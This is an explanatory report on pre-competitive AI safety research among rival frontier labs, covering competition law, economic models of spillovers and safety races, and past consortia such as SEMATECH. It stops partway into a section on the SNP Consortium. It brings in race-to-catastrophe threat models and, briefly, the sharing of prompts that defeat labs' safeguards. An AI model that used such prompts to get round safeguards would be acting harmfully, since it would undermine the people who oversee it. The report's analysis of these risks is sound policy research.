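# Shared safety research among competing AI companies: consortia, innovation and competition law

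## What is pre-competitive research?

Pre-competitive research is work whose results rival companies share and then build on separately in competing products. Chip makers took it up in the 1980s and drug companies followed. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, now do some too. They mainly share safety work, including warnings about attacks, tests of one another's models, jointly funded research and draft standards. Some of this work runs through the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of the largest US developers. A consortium is a standing body through which several organisations fund, run or share research.

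In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told a briefing in Washington that OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on AI safety for several weeks (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Within days, four consumers filed a lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had agreed to slow AI down (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Joint safety research and a joint slowdown are both called cooperation, but they are very different, and most of the disputes in this field are about where one ends and the other begins.

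### Where the term comes from

The most careful definition is in a US regulation on defence research, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Advanced research*. It defines pre-competitive work as early-stage research that competing companies will do together because it is still too far from any particular product for them to need to keep the results to themselves. The glossary of the Institute of Medicine's *Extending the Spectrum of Precompetitive Collaboration in Oncology Research* (2010), the record of a workshop on cancer drugs, uses a looser definition that covers any collaboration among competitors towards goals that a group can reach more effectively and that could benefit everyone. Members of a price-fixing ring also reach their goal more effectively as a group, so only the condition that everyone could benefit excludes them. Distance from the product is the better test, although it isn't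 sharp, because it depends partly on what competitors are willing to share, and that changes.

Pre-competitive research took hold in the semiconductor industry. US chip makers were known as fierce competitors, yet they launched the Semiconductor Research Corporation in 1982 and SEMATECH, a consortium for research on chip manufacturing, in 1987. According to the National Academies, both pooled expertise and lowered costs. Congress also used the term in the U.S. Code, where *Semiconductor Technology Council* gives a council that advises SEMATECH the task of "fostering precompetitive cooperation" among industry, government and universities.

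Drug companies turned to pre-competitive research because their own research was going badly. John Wagner of Merck told the 2010 workshop that the number of new drugs per research dollar had been falling since 1970, and that only about 5 percent of cancer compounds that entered human trials reached the market. Each company was also paying to build much the same data systems as its rivals. According to the Institute of Medicine, participants thought competitors could safely share data standards, biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease or of a drug's effect), control data and results from failed trials, toxicity findings, models of disease, clinical methods and contract wording.

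According to *Donated chemical probes for open science*, drug companies once regarded almost all of their research and development as competitive, but over about a decade they came to treat more and more of it as pre-competitive. Thinh Nguyen, counsel for the non-profit Science Commons, attributed the change to companies seeing their strength in exploiting data rather than generating it, which made the data safer to give away. Bryn Williams-Jones of Pfizer made a similar point: "Precompetitive is not what you've got, but what you do with it."

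The line between shared and private work therefore shifts as the business changes, and a consortium has to state where it currently lies. The Biomarkers Consortium, which began work in 2007 and counts 12 of the largest drug companies among its members, has a rule against validating biomarkers in areas that directly intersect with compounds a particular company is developing. An AI consortium would find such a rule harder to write because, while drug companies sell different drugs for different diseases, frontier labs all sell roughly the same general-purpose models, and almost any finding about these models is relevant to what every lab sells.

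Sharing of this kind deliberately creates spillovers, which are benefits of one firm's research that reach other firms without payment. Spillovers also happen without a consortium. Merck once published the structure of the protein that its HIV drug was meant to block, and many people inside the company thought they were "giving away the keys to the kingdom". Gregory Curt of AstraZeneca told the workshop that publication had no effect on Merck's HIV programme and helped the rest of the field. His account suggests that companies can overestimate what a piece of knowledge is worth to a rival who still has to turn it into a product. But it is one anecdote from a meeting of people who favoured sharing, and it doesn't establish that sharing such knowledge is usually harmless to the company that publishes it.

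### What it is not

Other arrangements between rivals can look like pre-competitive research from outside. A useful test for each is which decisions the companies still make independently after the joint work ends.

Companies make fewer decisions independently when they develop a product together. Merck and AstraZeneca each put an experimental cancer compound into a two-drug combination and began testing it in people in December 2009. They aimed to sell a product together and shared costs and decisions, though each could still test other combinations on its own. Pearl Huang, who put the deal together for Merck, did not consider it pre-competitive, because success would give the partners "a huge competitive advantage".

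A merger goes further, since one company is left where there were two, and nobody remains to build on the results separately.

A standard is a specification that many companies follow, such as a common data format or a minimum set of safety tests. Standards often grow out of pre-competitive research, and the drug companies counted data standards among the things to share. Companies can ignore research findings, but a standard with any force affects what they may sell, so even a beneficial standard can shut some companies out.

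Members of a cartel agree not to compete, typically by fixing prices, rigging bids or dividing up markets. A cartel may produce no knowledge, and its members profit because customers lose the option of buying from a competitor. A consortium can bring the same people together, which is much of the reason competition authorities take an interest in consortia.

### Where AI activities fall

By the same test, AI safety work ranges from activities that don't affect the labs' commercial decisions to activities that are themselves commercial decisions.

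| Activity | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A shared benchmark: common test questions with a scoring rule | Plainly pre-competitive | Any lab can run it, and it holds no one's product plans |
| A vulnerability report, such as a prompt that defeats several labs' safeguards | Plainly pre-competitive | The content is technical, and each lab makes its own fix |
| A test of a rival's unreleased model | Mostly pre-competitive | The findings concern safety, but the testers also learn what the rival is about to sell |
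| A training method that makes models follow instructions more reliably | Doubtful | It makes the model safer and the product better |
| A common rule on which tests a model must pass before release | Doubtful | It can raise safety, and it can also delay products or keep some out |
| Launch dates, or a promise to hold a model back | Plainly competitive | Rivals would be settling together what customers get and when |
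| Prices and the division of customers | Plainly competitive | This is ordinary cartel conduct |

Official support for the two ends of this line comes from computer security. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a joint statement on companies that warn each other of cyberattacks. They wrote that such information is typically very technical and very different from "current or future prices and output or business plans". Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) holds that the same is true of AI. That seems right for a vulnerability report, but it is less clearly right for a warning that a lab's next model can help design a pathogen, because competitors would also learn from it how capable the model is, which is business information.

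The middle of the line is so crowded for two reasons. The first is that safety can be a selling point. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the ordinary economics of product safety: customers who prefer safer products, and can recognise them, will pay more for them, and a company that releases an unsafe product loses reputation. A bank that wants a model to handle customer accounts, for example, will care whether a stranger can prompt the model to leak account details. The lab with the best defence against such leaks has an advantage, which it loses if it shares the defence with competitors. Askell and colleagues doubt, however, that most buyers can judge how safe a complex model is. Where they can't, safety earns a lab little, so the lab loses little by sharing its safety research.

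The other reason is that research on making models obey also makes them more useful. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training moves the model towards the answers they prefer. Safety researchers developed it to get AI systems to do what people want, but it also helped turn text predictors, which merely continue whatever a user types, into assistants that people pay for. A consortium that shared an advance like this would be sharing product development as well as safety research.

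*Safetywashing* (2024) measures the overlap. It combines each common chat model's results on many benchmarks into a single score for general capability, which accounts for around 70 percent of model performance across those benchmarks. It then computes how closely each safety benchmark correlates with that score and with the computing power used in training. Many of the safety benchmarks correlate closely with both, so a lab can report progress on safety simply by training a bigger model. A lawyer or a competitor can therefore learn very little about whether a project is pre-competitive from the fact that it is labelled "safety". A low correlation shows that a benchmark measures something other than general capability, but not that the benchmark is any good. The study looks for "differential" progress, meaning techniques that improve safety disproportionately, and a consortium could sensibly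 look for the same thing.

Because safety research overlaps with product research, labs could pool work that mainly improves their products and describe it as safety research. A lab could also justify keeping a valuable safety method to itself by saying, truthfully, that sharing it would help rivals compete.

### Why agreements between rivals attract competition law

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) exists to keep companies competing for customers. The FTC's *Competition Counts* lists the harms the law is meant to prevent: higher prices, lower quality, and fewer goods or services. A company keeps its price down and improves its product largely because a rival might take its customers. An agreement between the two companies can remove that worry even if it doesn't mention price. For example, if two labs agree not to release a better model before spring, neither has to hurry,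 and their customers wait longer for a better model.

Competition enforcers scrutinize any agreement between rivals, even a benign one. The FTC accepts that competitors sometimes need to collaborate and that their dealings are often good for competition. It sees a risk when they interact so much that they no longer act independently, or when collaborating lets them wield market power together. Courts treat the most blatant agreements, such as price fixing, as always illegal. Enforcers judge other agreements, normally including shared research, by their purpose and effect.

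A collaboration can restrict competition even if its purpose is good. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) recalled a long history of industry collaborations that set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Safety is also part of a product's quality, and companies are supposed to compete on quality. Rivals may serve the public by agreeing on a minimum level of safety for every model, but they form a cartel if they agree that no one need exceed it.

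### Three aims that can conflict

People who argue about joint safety work want some mix of innovation (new and better products), competition (rivals who keep each other honest) and safety (products that don't harm their users or anyone else). These often support each other, but any one of them can increase without another.

Sharing research can help innovation but hurt some competitors, as with human gene sequences, which small companies hoped to sell and drug researchers wanted to use freely. In the early 1990s, start-ups such as Human Genome Sciences and Incyte began filing patents on short stretches of DNA that identify genes, and by early 1994 they had claimed tens of thousands. Patents were what young biotechnology companies had to sell. Some established drug companies worked to keep the sequences in the public domain, where any laboratory could build on them. Sturdy (2025), in *The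 commercial roots of the genomic commons*, argues that the drug companies did this to protect their influence over the industry and not out of public spirit.

Askell and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between innovation and safety with a speed limit on self-driving cars, which makes the cars safer but less useful as transport. Testing also takes time, and the delay matters most when being first to market is very valuable. They acknowledge that being first may not be so valuable, since latecomers can learn from a leader's mistakes and sometimes do better.

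Competition and safety conflict in the slowdown lawsuit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that coordinating on the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Stan reports that the complaint draws on the companies' public statements. If the labs did agree to slow down, the public might get more time to prepare for dangerous systems, but paying subscribers would get slower improvement for their money. The suit concerns those subscribers' losses, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

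Not everyone agrees that these last two aims conflict. Europe's top antitrust enforcer thinks competition among AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In the same article, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about the proposed safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

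## Why would rival companies share safety work, or refuse to?

The simplest case for a consortium is a safety method that is worth developing only if labs share the cost. Suppose a method costs 4 to develop and is worth 3 to each of two competing labs. Neither will fund it alone, since it would lose 1. If they split the cost, each pays 2 for something worth 3 and comes out 1 ahead.

Now suppose customers want the method too, so a lab with exclusive use of it takes business worth 3 from its rival. That lab gains 3 from the method and 3 from the new business, pays 4 and nets 2. Sharing would have given it only 1, so it develops the method alone and keeps it secret. The rival loses 3, and the joint total falls from 2 to −1.

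The rival can respond by developing the same method itself. It then pays 4 for something worth 3 and wins back its business, so it ends up 1 behind instead of 3. The owner loses its extra business and is also 1 behind. Two labs that expect this outcome would both do better to share from the start. The rival could also try to buy the method, which is worth 6 to it (3 in use and 3 in business kept), while selling would cost the owner only 3. But ideas are hard to sell because a buyer wants to see what it is paying for, and once it has seen the idea it may no longer need to pay. Secrecy is therefore most profitable when rivals can neither copy a method quickly nor agree on a price for it.

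Labs can also get things from each other that they couldn't produce alone at any price. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) points to joint testing, which can catch failures that one lab would miss, and to reports of incidents and near-misses, which let one lab avoid repeating another's mistake. Pooled computing power could also let smaller labs run safety tests they would otherwise skip.

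### Spillovers and the amount of research

In the example, the method is either secret or shared. Most research is only partly secret, because some of it leaks out through publications, departing staff and the product itself. The best-known model of how such spillovers affect joint research is in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988).

Two firms sell the same product at a price P = a − Q, where Q is the total quantity they sell. Firm i's cost per unit is A − x_i − βx_j, where x_i is its own research and x_j is its rival's. The spillover, β, is the share of the rival's research that also lowers firm i's cost, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Research of amount x costs γx²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the last. The firms first choose how much research to do, then compete for sales.

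Once they have done their research, each firm sells

q_i = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x_i + (2β − 1)x_j] / 3.

The main result follows from the last term. A rival's research helps firm i by leaking to it, but hurts firm i by lowering the rival's own costs. These effects cancel at β = 1/2. When its rival does more research, firm i sells more if β is above 1/2 and less if β is below 1/2.

A firm that chooses its research alone ignores what the research does to its rival. Firms that choose together, to maximise their combined profit, take that effect into account. Research per firm is then

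- separately: x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
- together: x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5γ − (1 + β)²]

The joint figure is larger only if 1 + β > 2 − β, or β > 1/2. Cooperating firms do more research when spillovers are large because they count the benefit to each other. They do less when spillovers are small, because much of what each firm gained from research was business taken from the other, which they have no reason to fund together.

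With a = 150, A = 60 and γ = 2, the formulas give these results:

| Spillover β | How the firms choose research | Research per firm | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Separately | 15.8 | 71.1 | 1,309 |
| 0.8 | Together | 28.1 | 56.3 | 1,406 |
| 0.2 | Separately | 23.7 | 71.1 | 997 |
| 0.2 | Together | 14.3 | 78.6 | 1,071 |

The firms earn more by cooperating whether the spillover is large or small, but customers gain only when it is large. When it is small, cooperation cuts research by 40 percent and raises the price. So rivals' desire to do research together is no evidence that they will do more of it.

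Customers are worse off if the firms also jointly decide how much to sell. When spillovers are large, the firms do even more research because they keep more of the gain, but they sell less than firms that don't cooperate at all. This is an argument for letting rivals share research while making them compete in the market.

The threshold of 1/2 assumes that cooperation leaves the spillover unchanged, which is often wrong. In an erratum under the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) note that firms in a research agreement leak more to each other than firms outside it do, and that β reaches 1 if members communicate perfectly and use everything they learn. They also expect pre-competitive research to spill over more than work on a specific product. If an agreement raises β from 0.2 to 0.8 in the example above, research per firm rises from 23.7 to 28.1. The concern is with rivals that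 coordinate their research budgets but exchange few results.

Firms can do joint and private research at the same time. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that do both, and in that model the information they share also makes their private research more productive. A consortium can therefore increase competition between its members as well as replace part of it.

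The model only partly applies to safety. In the model, research cuts a firm's own costs, but much of the benefit of safety goes to people who are neither the lab nor its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes harm to such third parties as a typical market failure, because the cost of developing the product doesn't include all of its cost to society. Two labs that maximised their combined profit would still leave out that harm. On the other hand, an accident at one lab could expose all of them to lawsuits or regulation, so a lab may benefit from a rival's safety work even if it learns nothing from it. The model omits this effect, which is a reason to share even below the threshold.

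In the model, higher sales are good for customers, whereas wider use of a dangerous AI system may not be. The model also leaves out time pressure. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin called their analysis "very partial". The general lesson that labs hold back most where safety work wins customers and rivals can't easily copy it probably carries over to AI, but the figure of 1/2 does not.

### Racing to be first

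Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled what happens when teams are in a hurry. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model works like this:

- Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
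- The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first.
- With probability s the winner's AI works, and with probability 1 − s there is a disaster.
- A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 1 a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of the n teams lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e × s, so the expected gain is εes/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, they choose complete safety. For five teams with e = 1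 and µ = 2, the safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues solved two more cases. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', the weaker teams take the bigger risks, since they have no other way to win. If everyone knows everything, the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up, so it takes few precautions when the two are close and many when it has a long lead. Their formulas give these chances of disaster at µ = 2:

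| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

More teams usually means more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Adding teams then makes the winner less likely to be a weak one that cut corners. Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own.

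A consortium might reduce enmity between labs, but it also tells them more about each other. When one lab tests another's unreleased model, it learns how close the race is. If two teams are at full enmity and each knows only its own capability, the risk is 33 percent. Cooperation that reveals both teams' capabilities lowers the risk to 23 percent if it also halves their enmity, but raises it to 42 percent if they remain just as hostile.

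Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach the opposite conclusion about information. They find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while, because one can speed ahead and build a lead before its rival notices. In their model, two profit-seeking firms can change speed at any moment while a safety threshold advances steadily. If the more advanced firm goes beyond the threshold, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, each can hold back out of self-interest, without government intervention. In between, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends largely on what each firm expects of the other.

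The two papers reach different conclusions because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other. Information about a rival is dangerous if a lab can use it only to decide how much safety to sacrifice, but useful if the lab can match the rival's restraint or breach with its own. Frontier labs release models often and watch each other closely, which looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model. But if a single breakthrough could decide the race, a lab that was overtaken might never be able to respond.

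Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, mostly agrees with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of the number of competitors. Each lab in Gan's model decides how much of its computing power to use for building stronger models. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. Each lab keeps the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger. Each lab puts 11 percent of its computing power into stronger models when there are two labs, 50 percent when there are three, and 95 percent, the most Gan's model allows, when there are four.

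Gan set the strength of the contest so that the result for three labs would be 50 percent, and took other inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The percentages are therefore not forecasts. The calculation assumes that the industry's total danger at any given speed is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

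### What makes cooperation possible

Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, treat safety as a collective action problem. Every lab would be better off if all of them took care, but each expects to do better by cutting corners. When one lab spends less on safety in order to move faster, the others fall behind and have a reason to do the same. The labs can end up in much the same competitive positions as before, but with riskier systems.

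A price war is also a collective action problem for companies, as Askell and colleagues point out, but it benefits customers. Competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to avoid price wars. Cutting corners on safety is different when outsiders bear part of the harm and the labs themselves would prefer safer systems.

Whether a lab takes care can depend on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose each lab gets 3 if both take care and 1 if neither does. If only one takes care, the careful lab gets 0 and the careless one gets 4. A lab then gets 1 more by being careless whatever its rival does, so trusting its rival gives it no reason to take care. Now suppose lawsuits or lost customers reduce what the only careless lab gets from 4 to 2. Taking care is then the better choice if the lab thinks its rival will probably take care too. If the only careful lab also gets 0.5 rather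 than 0, a chance above one in three is enough.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- *High trust*: each lab expects the others to cooperate.
- *Shared upside*: labs gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- *Low exposure*: a lab loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- *Low advantage*: a lab gains little by cheating while the others cooperate.
- *Shared downside*: labs lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

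Joint research can help with several of these. A shared solution to a safety problem makes it easier for a lab to be careful, so the lab loses less if its rivals are not. Working together also lets each lab see what the others are doing. Askell and colleagues suggest projects such as common benchmarks, shared datasets for safety research, and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has certain properties. Labs can do all this and still compete on everything else.

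Labs also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because a lab that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate. But Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme is simpler than reality. Labs can cooperate to different degrees or neglect safety without meaning to, and rivals may disagree about whether anyone has broken an agreement. A close race makes cooperation harder because a lab gains more by cheating.

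In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and offered a chance to catch up. Their choices depended on what their opponent had just done, and players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This fits the idea that people cooperate if others do, and it suggests that a consortium may have most trouble keeping a member that is losing. Still, a participant in an experiment has much less at stake than a frontier lab, and no board or investors to answer to. Evidence from the industry is thin. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* there is little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

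### When competition produces safety

Competition also gives companies a reason to make products safer, as long as unsafe products cost them money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines a market in which one company provides a model and several competing firms build products on it. Travel agencies, for example, might use the model to run chatbots, and a chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice damages the agency's reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for more safety training.

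Tsoy finds that the competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. For five firms that sell fairly similar products (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that a firm gains about 3.7 times as much from cutting its accident costs as the industry does, because most of the firm's gain is profit that its rivals lose.

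If those firms decided together how much to spend on safety, they would therefore want to spend less. The same mechanism appears in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model when spillovers are small. It is the best economic reason to be suspicious when rivals agree on how much safety to offer, rather than just share a safety technique.

Even in Tsoy's model, competition doesn't always help, because it cuts into profits and can leave firms with less reason to invest. The provider may also spend too little, because its safety work benefits all the firms that use its model and it can't charge them for the full benefit. Frontier labs are in the provider's position whenever other companies build on their models. Tsoy's main model assumes that the provider is not liable for accidents and suffers no direct damage to its reputation, and it leaves out catastrophic risks.

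That omission matters because the usual incentives weaken as the harm grows. A court can't make a company pay more than it has, so a company may give too little weight to disasters that would cost far more than it is worth. Customers can learn from small failures and switch to another company, but they can't do that with a catastrophe. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. AI companies face weaker forms of the same pressures.

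The case for relying on competition is strongest for failures that customers notice and can trace to a product, such as bad advice or leaked account details, and weakest for rare disasters that mostly hurt people who aren't customers. A lab has less commercial reason to keep its work on those disasters secret, but also less reason to do the work at all.

### When shared safety work speeds up the race

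Safety research can lead a lab to go faster, because the lab gains less by waiting when development is less dangerous. Gan models a scenario in which three labs race at full speed with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes this figure rather than estimating it, and it is at the high end of the range considered. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept to the same pace, the risk would fall to 63 percent. But the labs respond by raising the share of computing power they devote to stronger models from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tried, the faster race cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain.

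That still leaves most of the gain, so it is hardly an argument against sharing safety research. Fudenberg and Koh even find that faster progress on safety makes firms more willing to hold back. Their model differs from Gan's in what safety research can achieve. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stays level with the safety threshold faces no risk, so faster safety progress makes the safe path more profitable. In Gan's model, labs have no risk-free path, and safety research only makes each step less dangerous. If researchers can establish that a given level of capability is safe, sharing their work should encourage restraint, but if they can only reduce the odds of disaster, labs will use some of the benefit to move faster.

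Sharing can also speed up a rival by revealing how far ahead a lab is. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders patch their systems. The warning helped defenders, but it also revealed to competitors that Anthropic had a model that could find such flaws. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses the episode to introduce a model of this dilemma.

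In Ding's model, a lab has proof that some capability is dangerous and must decide whether to publish a warning. Defenders can act on the warning, but a rival can read it as a hint that the lab has made progress, since dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, and may speed up to catch up. A lab with a valuable lead loses most from this, so advanced labs stay silent more often than others. Under some conditions the rival speeds up after only some warnings, because if it always did, so many advanced labs would stay silent that most warnings would come from labs not worth chasing.

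Ding doesn't show that Anthropic's announcement changed what any competitor did, and says public records aren't enough to answer the question. There is better evidence that labs react to news of progress in general. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

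In this model, paying labs to issue more warnings can make each warning more likely to prompt a rival to speed up. But when a lab's only reward for a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk even after counting the rival's response, because the lab would stay silent unless the protection outweighed the extra danger. Ding also finds that adding a confidential channel with a narrower audience can sharply reduce how often a public warning makes a rival speed up. That favours a consortium that can pass a warning to the people who need to fix the problem without telling every competitor which lab found it.

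## What happened when other industries did research together?

In economic models, a research consortium can increase or reduce research and help or hurt customers. Economists have been able to check these predictions against the hundreds of joint research ventures that companies in other industries have run since the 1980s. The benefits they have measured are mostly modest. Harm is harder to measure because companies hide it, but two cases involving car exhaust closely resemble what critics fear from AI labs.

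### SEMATECH

In the early 1980s Japanese chip makers were rapidly taking market share from American ones. In 1987 fourteen US companies, including Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments and AT&T, founded SEMATECH to improve how they made chips. The US Department of Defense, which worried about depending on foreign chips, paid just under half of its budget of about $200 million a year. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes how the consortium worked and estimates its effect on members' research.

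Each SEMATECH member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $20 million paid 5 percent, and one with sales of $5 billion paid 0.3 percent. Executives at small firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they couldn't afford the dues or spare their best engineers. Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical employees, who spent 6 to 30 months at its site in Austin, Texas. Several executives told government auditors that technology spread most easily this way, from person to person.

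SEMATECH didn't design or sell chips, and members could do whatever research they liked on their own. At first, it delayed outsiders' access to its results. An equipment maker that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help couldn't sell it to non-members for a year. Members also had exclusive use of SEMATECH's knowledge for two years, after which other US companies could license it for a nominal royalty. Without such rules, a chip maker could skip the dues and buy the same machine as soon as members could. But non-members and equipment makers objected fiercely, and SEMATECH suspended the one-year ban in late 1991 and dropped the exclusive licences. Members still had first claim on new equipment, which put them six to nine months ahead.

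SEMATECH began by buying machines, experimenting with them on its own production lines and passing on what it learned. Around 1990 it moved towards paying equipment makers to build better machines. Its budget for projects with equipment makers rose from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million, out of a total of $233 million, in 1991. Rivals can share this kind of work more easily because better suppliers help all of them and none has to reveal its own production methods. But LSI Logic, Micron and Harris left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had given up developing advanced production processes in order to give suppliers money. Intel, by contrast, believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million in return for about $17 million a year.

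Irwin and Klenow describe two ways SEMATECH might have changed its members' research spending. It might have committed them to research that each would otherwise have left to the others, which would raise their total spending. Or it might have let them share research that each would otherwise have done separately, which would lower it. A subsidy makes sense in the first case, but in the second, companies have every reason to pay for the consortium themselves.

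One study of the SEMATECH research consortium compared 71 US chip companies from 1970 to 1993, allowing for each firm's usual research spending, its age and the industry's good and bad years. Membership lowered research spending, including SEMATECH dues, by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. At 1991 sales levels, a cut of 1.4 percent of sales comes to about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the industry's research spending. Members' research spending still rose after 1988, from 10.5 to 11.4 percent of sales, but non-members' rose more, from 7.4 to 11.3 percent.

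The National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* describes this effect as small and only marginally significant. That is a little harsh, since the estimates for research as a share of sales are 2.7 to 3.8 times their standard errors. The sample is a bigger weakness, because it includes only six of the 14 members and leaves out IBM, AT&T and Motorola. Companies also chose whether to join, and those that did may have differed from the rest in ways the comparison misses.

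Lower spending may be good if members got the same knowledge for less money. It could also mean that they were trying less hard, as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model predicts for rivals who coordinate when spillovers are small. The first explanation is more likely, because SEMATECH never set its members' own research budgets, but Irwin and Klenow's productivity figures are too noisy to confirm it. Irwin and Klenow also do not credit SEMATECH with the recovery of the US chip industry, which coincided with a falling dollar, a trade agreement with Japan and a market shift from memory chips to microprocessors. An AI lab could likewise pay into a safety consortium and trim its own safety team, so a large consortium budget is poor evidence that labs are doing more safety work.

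### Japan's consortia

SEMATECH is a single case, and Japan offers many more. Branstetter and Sakakibara's *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002) studies government-supported joint research projects among Japanese companies from 1980 to 1992, with usable data on about 145 projects. Officials generally looked for companies with complementary skills, often ones that didn't compete directly, and encouraged them to share all their results. The paper counts each member's patents in the technologies its consortium was working on, before, during and after the project, and compares them with the patents of similar companies that stayed out.

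Consortium members did better than outsiders, but by only about 5 percent in the strictest comparison. Their lead shrank or levelled off between the fourth and eighth years, when about half of the consortia were ending, and then grew again. Many of these consortia owned any patents that came directly from the joint work, so a company with a useful discovery gained by waiting until the project was over to patent it. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies did this, although the companies may also have needed time to apply what they had learned to their own research.

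The clearest predictor of a consortium's success was how similar its members' technology was, which Branstetter and Sakakibara measured by the overlap between the companies' patents. In one set of their estimates, a consortium one standard deviation above average on this measure raised its members' patenting by about 14 percent more than an average consortium did. Consortia also did better when research managers described the work as basic rather than applied. Because the same companies joined many consortia, Branstetter and Sakakibara could compare a single company's results across different consortia, so these findings don't just reflect good companies joining good projects.

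Members that sold competing products seem to have done worse. In the same estimates, one standard deviation more overlap in products lowered results by about 8 percent. But this effect was not statistically significant in the strictest test and changed sign in a smaller sample, so it is much less certain than the effect of similar technology. Neither central management nor, surprisingly, money made a clear difference. Branstetter and Sakakibara conclude that a consortium's design matters more than its budget, though they acknowledge their spending figures may be too rough to show an effect.

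*Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1998) found that companies that joined Japanese consortia often also spent more on research, whereas SEMATECH's members spent less. This may be because the Japanese consortia often brought together companies that weren't direct rivals. Patents are a poor measure of safety research, though, because much of it produces nothing a company would patent.

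### The SNP Consortium

Drug companies went further and gave their results to everyone. People's DNA differs at millions of single letters, called single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), which researchers use as markers when searching for genes linked to disease. In the late 1990s several private firms were building SNP databases and seeking patents, and drug companies risked having to pay several owners for something they all needed.

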